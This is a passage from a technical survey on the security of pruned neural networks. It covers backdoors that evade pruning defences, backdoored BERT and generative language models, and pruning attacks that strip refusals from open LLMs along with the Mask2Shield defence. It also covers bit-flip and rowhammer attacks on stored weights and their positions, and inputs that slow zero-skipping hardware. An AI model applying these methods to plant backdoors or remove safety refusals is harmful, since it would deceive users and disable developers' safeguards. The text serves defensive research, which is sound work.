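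The defender ranks units by their activity on clean images and ignores the size of their weights. Suppose a layer has four units whose average outputs are 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0 on clean images, and 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 1.2 on triggered ones. The defender has no triggered images, so they see only the first set of numbers. They delete the third and fourth units because both are inactive, which disables the backdoor without changing the network's output on clean images.

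### Sunglasses, noise and a sticky note

Liu and colleagues considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network and gets back one with a backdoor. The user has some clean test data that the company has never seen. To test the defence, the researchers rebuilt three published attacks:

- In a face-recognition network, anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses became a person of the attacker's choice. The network identified 97.8% of ordinary faces correctly, and the trigger always worked.
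- In a network that recognised spoken digits, a noise pattern made it report the next digit up. Ordinary accuracy was 99% and the trigger worked 77% of the time.
- In a traffic-sign detector, a sticky note on a sign made the detector confuse stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Ordinary accuracy was 85%, and the note wiped out 99% of it.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active unit, and stopped once accuracy on clean data had dropped by more than 4%. Attack success fell to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. The drop was sudden, but came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so clean accuracy is the only guide to when to stop.

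### Decoy units

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own defence. It has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the network on clean data.
2. The attacker deletes the units that stay quiet on clean inputs, as the defender would.
3. The attacker trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining units learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor. If there are too few units to learn both, the attacker puts one back and trains again.
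4. The attacker restores the deleted units, because the user ordered a network of a particular size. To keep them quiet, the attacker lowers each one's bias, a constant that the unit adds to its total.

The restored units are decoys. In the four-unit layer, the third and fourth units now output zero on every image, and the trigger instead raises the second unit's output from 0.6 to 1.4. Deleting the two decoys therefore has no effect on the backdoor. The second unit has the next lowest output, but the ordinary task also depends on it.

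In the attacked face network, about 84% of the last layer's units were inactive on both clean and triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell below 23% before pruning began to weaken the backdoor. In the speech network, pruning enough to lower the attack's success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original backdoor. The traffic-sign backdoor remained effective as accuracy fell. Backdoors therefore don't have to use units that are inactive on clean inputs, even if they usually do when the attacker takes no precautions.

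### Fine-tuning the pruned network

One defence against decoys is to prune the network and then fine-tune it on clean data. Ordinary training changes a unit's weights only if at least one training input activates the unit, so fine-tuning alone may not affect a backdoor in units that clean inputs leave inactive. Pruning deletes those units. A backdoor protected by decoys shares its units with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning does change its weights. The table gives attack success rates.

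| Network and attack | No defence (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Pruning, then fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech, original | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, with decoys | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, original | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, with decoys | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combined defence never lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It was much less effective for traffic signs, where the attacker's task is easier because any wrong answer counts as a success.

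The explanation doesn't fit every row. Fine-tuning alone removed the original face backdoor, although that backdoor used quiet units. And if pruning deletes only decoys, it should add nothing to fine-tuning against the decoy attack, but for speech the result was 52% without pruning and 0% with it. Perhaps pruning deleted some working units as well as the decoys.

Fine-tuning took only a few minutes on high-end GPUs, whereas training such networks from scratch can take days. Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker might still find weights from which fine-tuning never removes the backdoor. They tested only convolutional networks. Backdoors designed with pruning in mind have since proved more resistant, RIBAC to this defence and SUS to a later one, CLP.

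### Backdoors in very sparse networks

A developer who compresses a model for a device normally deletes small weights rather than units with low activations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined in *Quarantine* how this affects a backdoor when there is no clean data for fine-tuning. They trained image classifiers on data in which 1% of the images were poisoned, deleted the smallest fifth of the weights by magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again on the same data. They repeated this cycle until almost no weights were left.

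The pruned networks kept both their accuracy and their backdoors up to about 90% sparsity, so compression at the levels developers normally use does not remove the backdoors. However, every round of training reused the poisoned images, which gave the backdoors a chance to recover. The result applies most directly to developers who don't know that their training data is poisoned.

Beyond 99% sparsity, the backdoor could keep working after the network had lost nearly all its ordinary accuracy. In one ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked on 94.5% of images when ordinary accuracy was down to 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Chen and colleagues call such a network a "winning Trojan ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one that can learn the task equally well by itself.

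Finding this network without knowing the trigger requires another measurement. At each sparsity, the researchers trained the pruned network for ten more steps and compared the weights before and after, U and V. With E for the error on the training data, the score is

max over α of E(αU + (1 − α)V) − [E(U) + E(V)] / 2,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the two sets of weights. If both versions have an error of 40% and the worst mixture has 70%, the score is 30 points. For a network without a backdoor, it should be close to zero. A high peak at extreme sparsity suggests a backdoor and marks the network that has preserved it best.

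The ten steps of extra training also weakened the backdoor. They changed the surviving weights but not the mask, so the backdoor must depend partly on the values of those weights, although Chen and colleagues infer that it is encoded mostly in the mask.

With most of the ordinary task gone, the trigger is easier to reconstruct. The researchers searched both the dense and the very sparse network for the smallest patch that would produce each label, as Neural Cleanse does, starting from random noise instead of real photographs. On CIFAR-10, patches recovered from the dense network worked on 71.4% of images for a grey trigger, compared with 91.2% for patches from the sparse network. For a coloured trigger, the rates were 48.0% and 99.6%. The gap was widest for a subtler attack in which every poisoned training image keeps its correct label, with rates of 9.6% for the dense network and 99.8% for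 the sparse one. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the search picked the wrong target label on the dense network and the right one on the sparse network.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow. Reaching 99.97% sparsity takes 37 rounds of training if each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights. The method also needs the original training data, though this doesn't have to be clean. It therefore suits a company inspecting its own model before release. Someone who downloads a finished model from a hub usually doesn't have the training data, and an attacker who supplied the model is unlikely to provide it.

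### Language models

The 2018 rule is still a standard comparison for text classifiers. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses it with the same 4% stopping point. Newer defences often delete attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which other words affect how it processes a given word.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, compared six ways to choose which heads to delete. They tested only BERT, which is older and much smaller than the LLMs in the title, on sorting short texts into positive and negative. One trigger is an unusual sentence structure that begins with a subordinate clause, and the other is the style of the Bible or of poetry. Neither contains a special word. For each strategy, they deleted heads until accuracy on clean data reached a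 floor of 85%, then fine-tuned the model. The table gives the share of negative texts that the trigger turned positive, for four of the six strategies and three simpler or older defences.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger (%) | Style trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| PURE, an earlier head-pruning method | 34.5 | 29.5 |
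| Heads with the smallest effect on the loss | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Heads chosen by reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 28.1 |
| Heads with the least uncertain outputs | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| Random heads, several models combined | 37.5 | 32.3 |

The best strategy for each trigger beat ordinary fine-tuning by 7 to 10 points, but it beat fine-tuning with a higher learning rate by only 1.6 points for one trigger and 0.1 for the other. Results with the higher learning rate varied by nearly four points between runs, so these smaller leads could be due to chance, especially since each is the best of six attempts. After every defence, the trigger still flipped the labels of more than a quarter of the texts. Chapagain and colleagues do not report this rate for a clean model, which might also misclassify some of the oddly rewritten sentences.

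For models that generate text, the effect of pruning depends on what the backdoor does. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They pruned the models in five ways, removing attention heads, parts of the feed-forward layers (the other main component of these models), or single weights chosen by magnitude or at random. They expected pruning to destroy the backdoor before general ability, because the backdoor would occupy a few places and general ability would be spread widely.

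This held for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the heads lowered average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward parts lowered it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Deleting half of the individual weights lowered attack success to 2%, but the MMLU score fell to 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

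Backdoors that make a model's tone harshly negative behaved differently. At 50% sparsity, their success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. At 90% sparsity, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, in models that could no longer answer the test at all. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this kind of backdoor is spread through the model at least as widely as general ability. The result resembles what Chen and colleagues saw in very sparse image classifiers, but it needs more checking because another language model rated the tone, and the researchers don't report how often it rated the pruned models' answers as negative when the trigger was absent. Some of the increase may come from that model rating broken text as negative.

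A more selective method could remove a backdoor with less loss of normal performance. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless. They then compare each unit's activity with and without the string, and shrink the weights of the units whose activity changes most. They report that changing 0.1% of the units cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved 97% of normal performance, averaged over six models.

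The search may work without finding the exact trigger. In a Llama 2 model trained to obey harmful requests containing "BadMagic", the full word worked on 70% of requests and "Magic" alone on 36%. But the search adapts a known technique for finding jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues ran methods of this type on their backdoored models, they never recovered the planted trigger and found strings that broke the model's safety training in some other way. The units that Li and colleagues weaken may therefore be involved in jailbreaks in general as well as the backdoor. Weakening them would still be useful, but a search based on harmful requests would not target a backdoor that only changes the model's tone or promotes a product.

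### Removing a model's refusals

Attackers can use pruning in the same way, to remove a language model's refusals of harmful requests. Developers train these refusals late, with relatively little data, and they can end up depending on a small number of units. An attacker who holds the weights can delete those units and keep a model that otherwise works. According to *Mask2Shield*, one earlier attack deleted fewer than 0.6% of the units in the layers it targeted, and its success rate averaged 76.9% across more than 20 open models. Another, TwinBreak, reached about 95% after five rounds that each removed 1% of the candidates it had selected.

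This attacker is the model's user and wants help that the developer meant to withhold, whereas the contractor and the malicious supplier in earlier sections try to deceive the user. Checks on a hub don't prevent the attack, because the model is sound when the user downloads it. The developer's only chance to prevent it is before release, by making the refusals harder to remove.

### Training a model to refuse without those units

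*Mask2Shield* presents a defence that subjects the model to the attack during training. The developer finds the units most closely associated with refusals and switches them off whenever the model practises on a harmful request. The model must then learn to refuse with the units that remain. To stop it from refusing everything, each training step also includes a harmless request, for which all units stay on and the model learns to match the answer of a frozen copy of the original. The training minimises

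5 · L_refuse + 0.5 · L_match,

where L_refuse measures how far the impaired model is from giving a refusal and L_match how far the full model's answers have drifted from the original's. The developer switches the units back on afterwards, so the finished model runs as fast as before. The training set had only 600 pairs of requests, and most runs finished within an hour on one GPU.

The researchers tested ten models with between 1 billion and about 14 billion weights. After the defensive training, they let the attacker identify the refusal units again, because deleting the old ones would only have tested whether the model had learned to do without them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests succeeded against each of seven models after the attack. The figures for SafeNeuron, an earlier defence that freezes the refusal units and trains the rest of the model, come from its own publication.

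| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | *Mask2Shield* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 265 | 114 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 |

Across the ten models, the attack succeeded on 80 to 279 requests without the defence and on 1 to 44 with it. SafeNeuron did better on only one model in the table, Gemma.

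Choosing the right units was essential. When the researchers switched off the same number of random units during training, the attack still succeeded on 209 requests for the smallest Qwen model, compared with 220 when no units were switched off. Leaving out the harmless requests left the refusals just as robust, but between 27 and 73 out of 100 answers to school mathematics questions then contained refusal wording.

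The defence also worked against TwinBreak, which selects units differently. The researchers retrained four models for this test without any of TwinBreak's prompts. After five rounds of removal, at most 6% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded against any of the four. In TwinBreak's published results for undefended models, an average of 96% succeeded.

An attacker could respond by deleting more units. To test this on the defended Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers ranked its feed-forward units by how closely they were associated with refusals. Removing the top 2% let 11 of the 313 requests through, and removing the top 5% let 18 through. At 5%, about a third of the answers were no longer meaningful text. At 10%, no answers were meaningful, yet the judge still counted 16 successes, so some of the 18 successes at 5% may also have been gibberish.

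The defence had little effect on most models' performance on ordinary tasks, and some scores rose. Gemma had the largest drop, from 33.2% to 26.5% on school mathematics. Phi-4 fell from 90.2% to 88.3%.

These tests cover only an attacker who deletes units. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model or alter its internal values in other ways, and *Mask2Shield* claims no protection against either. In the main test, the attacker reused the settings that had worked on the undefended models, and one who adjusted them might do better. If an unprotected version of the same model is already public, the attacker can use that instead. The experiments also don't test pruning or quantizing the defended model, which a developer may do before shipping it on edge devices and which could disturb the refusals it has learned.

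## Bit flips in the stored positions of the weights

The attacks described so far interfere with how people train, prune or query a model. A bit-flip attack instead damages a sound model after the device has loaded it into memory, usually to make the model useless.

Most models don't fit in the memory on the processor chip, so the device keeps the weights in separate DRAM, its main memory. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers can flip bits there with equipment such as lasers, or remotely with rowhammer.

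In a pruned model, the attacker can flip position bits as well as value bits. The pruned example row has 0.9 at position 0 and 0.6 at position 2, which are 00 and 10 in binary. If the last bit of the second stored position flips, 10 becomes 11 and the 0.6 moves to position 3, where it multiplies the fourth input instead of the third. For x = (1, 0, 1, −1), the score falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

In general, moving a weight v from input j to input k changes the score by

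v · (xₖ − xⱼ),

which in this case is 0.6 × (−1 − 1) = −1.2. Pruning had disconnected the fourth input, and the flip reconnects it through a weight that training had fitted to a different input.

This row has three other position bits. Flipping the last bit of the first position moves the 0.9 to the second input, and the score falls to 0.6. Flipping the first bit of either position puts both weights on the same input. If the device adds them together, the score stays at 1.5, because the first and third inputs are equal. An attacker who tried all four flips would choose the one that lowers the score to 0.3.

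### SparseBFA's search for the worst bit

Lee and Chandrakasan (2022), in *SparseBFA*, apply this search to whole networks whose weights are stored with their coordinates. The attacker needs a copy of the pruned model and some data on which to measure its loss. The search for each flip works as follows:

1. The attacker goes through the layers one at a time and chooses a set of nonzero weights in each.
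2. For every chosen weight, the attacker flips each bit of its coordinates in turn and runs the model to measure the loss.
3. The attacker keeps the flip that raises the loss most, then starts again on the damaged model to find the next one.

Testing every surviving weight in a layer with dimensions N₁ to N_d takes

r · (N₁ × … × N_d) · (log₂ N₁ + … + log₂ N_d)

runs of the model. Lee and Chandrakasan label r "sparsity", but the formula only works if r is the share of weights kept. The first two factors then give the number of surviving weights, and the last gives the number of bits in each one's coordinates. For example, a layer of 512 by 512 weights at 95% sparsity keeps about 13,100 weights with 18 coordinate bits each. Choosing a single bit in that layer would take about 236,000 runs.

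The attacker can save time by testing only the most important weights, ranked by a score that developers also use for pruning. This score can be either the weight's magnitude or a first-order Taylor estimate, which multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss to predict how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. Testing only the top 1% of weights reduces the number of runs from 236,000 to about 2,400. The Taylor estimate worked best on ResNet-50.

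The Taylor estimate accounts for only part of a position flip's effect on the loss. If gⱼ is the gradient for a weight at position j, moving a weight v from position j to position k changes the loss by roughly v · (gₖ − gⱼ). The ranking uses only gⱼ, so the attacker still has to test the positions each weight could move to. A search that also estimated gₖ could probably be faster, so defenders shouldn't rely on the search being slow. This possible speedup is inferred from the formula and has not been tested.

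### How few flips it takes

The table gives the average number of bit flips that reduced each pruned classifier to nearly random guessing. The target was accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, and below 1% on Tiny ImageNet, where it gives 0.5%. Conv4FC2 is a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and WRN is a wide version of ResNet.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Flips, all layers | Flips, first and last layers excluded |
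|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4FC2, CIFAR-10 | 98.66 | 86.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 94.37 | 93.1 | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.37 | 90.1 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 94.37 | 60.2 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 92.50 | 43.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

It took an average of 34.2 flips to reduce the average precision of SSD300, an object detector, from 0.70 to 0.10. Random flips did no significant damage to ResNet-50, so the attack depends on finding the right bits. The average flip counts are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests five runs per network, so small differences between them mean little.

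In her doctoral thesis, *Towards Secure Machine Learning Acceleration*, Lee (2024) puts the number of flips at less than 0.00005% of the memory that holds a model's parameters. This roughly matches the results for attacks on all layers. When the first and last layers were excluded, though, the attack on WRN needed 12.8 flips among 8.34 million bits, or about 0.00015%.

The first layer is vulnerable because every later layer depends on it, and the attack often needed only a single flip there. Protecting the first and last layers raised the number of flips needed from 1.0 to 12.8 for WRN, but only from 6.8 to 8.8 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. A developer could store those two layers in dense form, which leaves no positions to flip. The first layer is usually small, and pruning often removes little from it. Dense storage would not protect the values in those layers, and no study has tested it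 as a defence.

### Whether sparser networks are weaker

Lee and Chandrakasan claim that sparser networks are more vulnerable because they give the attack a larger search space. Their example is Conv4FC2 on CIFAR-10, with the first and last layers excluded.

Their own cost formula implies the opposite, because the number of possible flips is proportional to the number of surviving weights and so shrinks as sparsity grows. Conv4FC2 has about 7.5 times fewer position bits at 98.66% sparsity than at 90%. Over the same range, the share of positions that are empty, where a weight could land, grows only from 90% to 98.66%.

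A more plausible explanation is that a sparser network's output depends more on each remaining weight, so misplacing one does more harm. This would fit their example, but testing it would require measuring the damage per flip at each sparsity level.

Comparing networks doesn't settle the question either. With the first and last layers excluded, the least sparse classifier, MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, needed the fewest flips, but it also started with the lowest accuracy and so had the least accuracy to lose. Three networks with the same sparsity, 94.37%, needed between 8.8 and 12.8 flips. The network's design and task seem to matter at least as much as sparsity over this range. The claim may hold for one network as a developer prunes it further, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

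### Flipping values instead

Most bit-flip attacks change the values of weights, and they work on dense and pruned models alike. The standard search, from 2019, uses gradients to rank the bits in each layer, tries the best candidates and keeps the most damaging one. SparseBFA later used a similar search on the stored positions of weights. Thirteen flips chosen this way among 93 million bits reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

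*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows that an attacker can choose which bits to flip without a search. The attack flips the sign bits of large weights in early layers, at most one in each convolutional kernel. It requires write access to the stored weights but no data, and its simplest form does not require running the model. Two flips removed 99.8% of a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Random sign flips were mostly harmless, and many networks tolerated up to 100,000 of them.

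Pruning is unlikely to help against this attack, because magnitude pruning keeps the large weights that the attack targets. In the example row, flipping the sign of the 0.9 changes the score on (1, 0, 1, −1) from 1.5 to −0.3 and the answer from "yes" to "no". None of the four position flips changes the answer on that input.

Value flips can also do more damage in principle. If every input to a row lies between 0 and some maximum, as it does after a layer that replaces negative outputs with zero, moving a weight can change the score by at most the weight's magnitude times that maximum. Reversing the weight's sign can change the score by up to twice as much. In floating-point formats, flipping an exponent bit can multiply the weight by an enormous factor. Position flips probably matter most when a developer has protected the values but not the positions, or has stored the values in so few bits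 that no single flip changes them much.

### How much precision an attacker needs

SparseBFA assumes the attacker can flip particular bits. According to *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), real attackers don't fully control how many bits flip or where, and the most common tools can typically induce only one chosen flip. Causing several is possible in theory but slow and unlikely to succeed. The results of 1.0 and 1.4 flips in the table are therefore much more worrying than those above 10.

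Two newer attacks need less information or precision, though neither targets the stored positions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, attack models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, a form that some mobile apps use. They flip bits in the program's code, which contains the network's structure, rather than in the weights. Their attacker knows the structure but not the weights, and finds promising bits by compiling other models with the same structure. On real DDR4 memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, and 71.1% of the successful attacks needed only one flip. Quantized models were vulnerable too, although they had required up to 23 times as many flips in earlier attacks on weights.

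*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents CoarseHammer, an attack on the parts of a quantized model stored at higher precision. Such a model keeps most of its weights in 8 bits or fewer but stores a few small arrays with more bits. In image classifiers, these are often the units' biases, stored as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit k of a bias changes it by 2ᵏ steps, so a flip in a high bit can push a whole channel to its limit on every input. So many bits in these arrays do serious damage when flipped that an attacker who can reach the arrays doesn't need to hit an exact bit.

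When the researchers could flip any bit in the target arrays, CoarseHammer reduced each of ten models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run took at most 24 flips. They also simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million can flip. There, the probability of being able to flip one specific bit was 0.26%, while the probability of being able to flip at least one bit in an image classifier's target arrays was at least 94.8%. CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs on this memory, while three earlier attacks never succeeded.

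The researchers also ran the attack on a real computer with an Intel processor and standard protections against rowhammer. The median attack reduced the accuracy of all four language models to chance, and that of a ResNet50 from 96% to 21%. A phone or camera would be a different target. The attacker's program has to run on the same device as the model, which is easier to arrange on a shared server than on a camera that runs only its maker's software. On a phone, the program could be a malicious app.

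None of these three studies presents its targets as pruned models. Galil and colleagues took most of their image classifiers from public collections of ordinary models. Chen and colleagues compiled 16 programs from three networks, some of them quantized, and Abumandour and colleagues used ten quantized models. All three attacks would probably work after pruning, because a pruned model still has large weights, program code and biases. But their results don't show whether an attacker could flip bits in the stored positions just as easily. SparseBFA needs exact bits and the pruned model's weights, so on current evidence it is less practical than CoarseHammer.

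### Other ways of storing positions

SparseBFA attacks positions stored as full coordinates, but devices often use more compact formats. No published experiment compares the formats under attack, although the effect of a bit flip in each one can be deduced from how the format works.

With 2:4 sparsity, each position has only two bits, so a flip can move a weight only within its group of four. An attacker has two possible moves per weight, compared with 18 in the example layer with full coordinates. But 2:4 pruning keeps half of the weights, so a layer of 512 by 512 weights has about 262,000 position bits, slightly more than the 236,000 it has as a coordinate list at 95% sparsity. A short move may still do harm, because neighbouring inputs can carry unrelated information. The attack would probably need more flips than at 95% sparsity because each weight matters less, but nobody has measured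 this.

Formats that store the gaps between positions could be more fragile. Suppose a row has weights at positions 0, 2, 5 and 6. After the first position, the device stores the gaps 2, 3 and 1. If one bit flip changes the first gap from 2 to 3, the weights end up at positions 0, 3, 6 and 7. That flip moves three weights, and in a long row it could move hundreds.

The compressed-row format has a similar weakness in the running counts that mark where each row ends. A bit flip in one count can assign weights to the wrong row, and a flip in a high bit can misassign many weights at once or make the program read past the end of the list. Like the arrays that CoarseHammer targets, these counts are small and wide, and almost any flip in them matters, so a developer with limited resources should protect them before the individual positions.

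### Checks on values and on order

Many defences cover only the values of the weights. *DeepNcode* (2024) protects quantized weights by encoding them, and analyses 7,500 attacks to determine which changes the code must detect. In 8-bit networks, most attacks changed one or two bits of a weight and none changed more than four. A code in which any two valid entries differ in at least five bits would detect all of those changes. But if the code covers only the values, it will miss every bit flip in the positions. That could leave a large part of the model exposed, since positions took up more than 40% of the space in the compressed AlexNet described earlier.

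Range checks on the weights also miss these bit flips, because a weight that moves keeps its value. Restricting the range of a network's intermediate values might catch some of the effects, but it did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six image classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested. Eight-bit arithmetic already limits those values to nearly the same range.

A check specific to positions that needs little computation is to confirm that they are in increasing order, as they normally are in a sparse format. No study has measured how well this works. A 2:4 group has six possible masks and four position bits, which gives 24 possible single-bit flips. Twelve of them leave the positions in increasing order and would pass the check, including the flip in the example, which changes the positions from (0, 2) to (0, 3).

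The check does slightly better on a longer row. If 95% of the positions are empty at random, a flip that moves a weight by m places goes unnoticed with probability 0.95ᵐ. In a row of 512 weights, flipping one of the nine bits of a position moves the weight by 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 256 places. The check misses 44% of these flips on average, catching nearly all the long moves but missing most of the short ones. When positions are stored as gaps, the check catches a flip only if it pushes a weight past the end of the row, because adding up positive gaps always gives increasing positions.

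A parity bit would do better for 2:4 groups. It records whether the number of ones among the four position bits is odd or even, so it exposes any single flip in them. With 8-bit values, a group takes up 20 bits, so the extra bit adds 5% to storage. Two flips in the same group would cancel out and go undetected.

### Checks on the whole memory

A checksum over a larger block can cover values, positions and row counts together. The device has to check it after loading the model into memory, since checking the file when the app starts won't reveal later flips. The device reads the weights on every run, so it could check each block as it arrives. A deliberate attacker can evade a simple sum by changing one position from 10 to 11 and another from 11 to 10, which leaves the total unchanged. Even a stronger checksum offers limited protection if the attacker can also alter the stored checksum.

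Error-correcting memory repairs flipped bits as the processor reads the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flip in each 64-bit word and detect two. It should correct nearly all of SparseBFA's flips, because the 11.8 flips for ResNet-50 are spread over 36.5 million bits and would mostly fall in different words. An attacker would need at least three flips in one word to have a chance of getting past it. This makes the attack much harder but not impossible, and consumer devices often lack error-correcting memory.

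The most complete protection is authenticated encryption. The chip encrypts each block of data before writing it to main memory and attaches a short tag calculated with a secret key. When the chip reads the block back, it recalculates the tag and rejects the block if the tags don't match. Without the key, an attacker can't calculate a valid tag for a changed block. The method treats all data alike, so it protects the stored positions whatever the storage format.

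Lee built an accelerator of this kind for edge and mobile devices. It ran less than 4% slower than an unprotected one, used 16.5% more energy for each multiplication and addition, and devoted 8.1% of its area to security. The extra energy use could matter for a battery-powered camera. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) reports a design for servers and edge devices that reduces such overhead by avoiding unnecessary memory accesses. Both designs require new chips, so owners can't add them to existing phones and cameras.

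Detecting a flip is only useful if the device can recover from it. Abumandour and colleagues tested a defence that runs a second, smaller model beside the main one and compares their answers. The defence flagged more than 96% of inputs after CoarseHammer's attack but could not restore the correct outputs. A device could reload the model from permanent storage after such a warning, which would undo flips in main memory unless the stored file was also damaged. The attacker could then attack again, so the device would also need to stop using the affected memory or shut down the program responsible.

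Heavy pruning may itself offer some protection. If it shrinks a model enough to fit entirely in on-chip memory, as Han and colleagues hoped to do to save energy, the weights and their positions no longer have to stay in DRAM, where rowhammer works. They would still pass through DRAM or storage on the way to the chip, and an attacker with physical access could still try to disturb the chip itself.

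## Attacks through hardware that skips zeros

Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so they slow down when there are fewer zeros. An attacker can choose inputs that slow such a device down, or watch its timing and memory traffic to learn about the model or the data it is processing. Unlike bit-flip attacks, these attacks don't change the model in memory.

### How skipping zeros saves work

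Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a unit's score, so the hardware can skip the multiplication. Some zeros are pruned weights, which stay in the same places for every input. Others are activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the positions of these zeros change with the input. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero.

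On hardware that skips zeros, the pruned example row, (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0), needs two multiplications, or only one if the third input is also zero. Suppose an attacker raises that third input from 0 to 0.01. The hardware now has to do two multiplications instead of one, but the score rises by only 0.006.

The table gives the number of multiplications for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units at 90% sparsity, assuming that zero weights and zero activations occur independently of each other.

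| Hardware | 500 nonzero activations | 700 nonzero activations |
|---|---|---|
| Skips nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Skips zero weights | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Skips zero activations | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Skips both | 50,000 | 70,000 |

The extra 200 nonzero activations add 40% to the work on any hardware that skips zero activations. Pruning greatly reduces the layer's work but does not shrink that percentage. Hardware that skips only zero weights is unaffected. This should include the 2:4 circuits in NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which skip half the multiplications whatever the input.

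Energy use rises with the number of multiplications, and so does memory traffic if the accelerator stores activations without their zeros. Finding the nonzero values and matching them up adds overhead, which offsets some of the savings from skipping zeros. Shi, Kneip and colleagues (2025) stress in *Sparsity-Aware Hardware* that designers need to understand these overheads to benefit from sparsity.

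### Inputs that leave fewer zeros

Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, designed an attack that makes a network slower without changing its answers. The attacker alters an image x to minimise

−(1/k) Σₗ ωₗ Σₐ tanh(βa) + c · L(f(x; W), ŷ),

where a runs over the activations entering layer l, k is the number of units in the network, and ωₗ is larger for layers that take more time or energy. The first part counts nonzero activations. An exact count has no useful slope, so the formula uses tanh, which rises smoothly. With β = 20, an activation of 0 counts as 0 and one of 0.1 counts as 0.96.

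The second part keeps the answer the same. The label ŷ is the network's output for the unaltered image, even if that output was wrong, because the attacker only wants the device's behaviour to look normal. Keeping the answer the same barely weakens the attack. On a network that reads handwritten digits, ignoring the second part cut activation sparsity by a factor of 1.85, but accuracy fell by 70%. With c = 0.3, the factor was 1.83 and accuracy did not fall. The attack pushes many values from just below zero to just above it, where each requires a full multiplication but barely affects the result.

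Krithivasan and colleagues tested the digit reader, two CIFAR-10 networks and VGG16 on ImageNet. In one setting, they limited the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The largest change allowed, if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would move each colour value by about 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the other, the change could be any size, which they argue is realistic for a self-driving vehicle because nobody inspects the images. The table gives the range over the four networks, with the average in brackets.

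| Effect of the attack | Limited change | Unlimited change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity divided by | 1.16–1.52 (1.25) | 1.55–1.82 (1.70) |
| Time multiplied by | 1.12–1.43 (1.19) | 1.37–1.59 (1.48) |
| Energy-delay product multiplied by | 1.18–1.67 (1.32) | 1.51–1.99 (1.79) |

The paper's headline figures are a slowdown of 1.12 to 1.59 times and an increase in energy-delay product of 1.18 to 1.99 times. These ranges combine results from the two settings, and the upper ends apply only when the attacker may change the image without limit.

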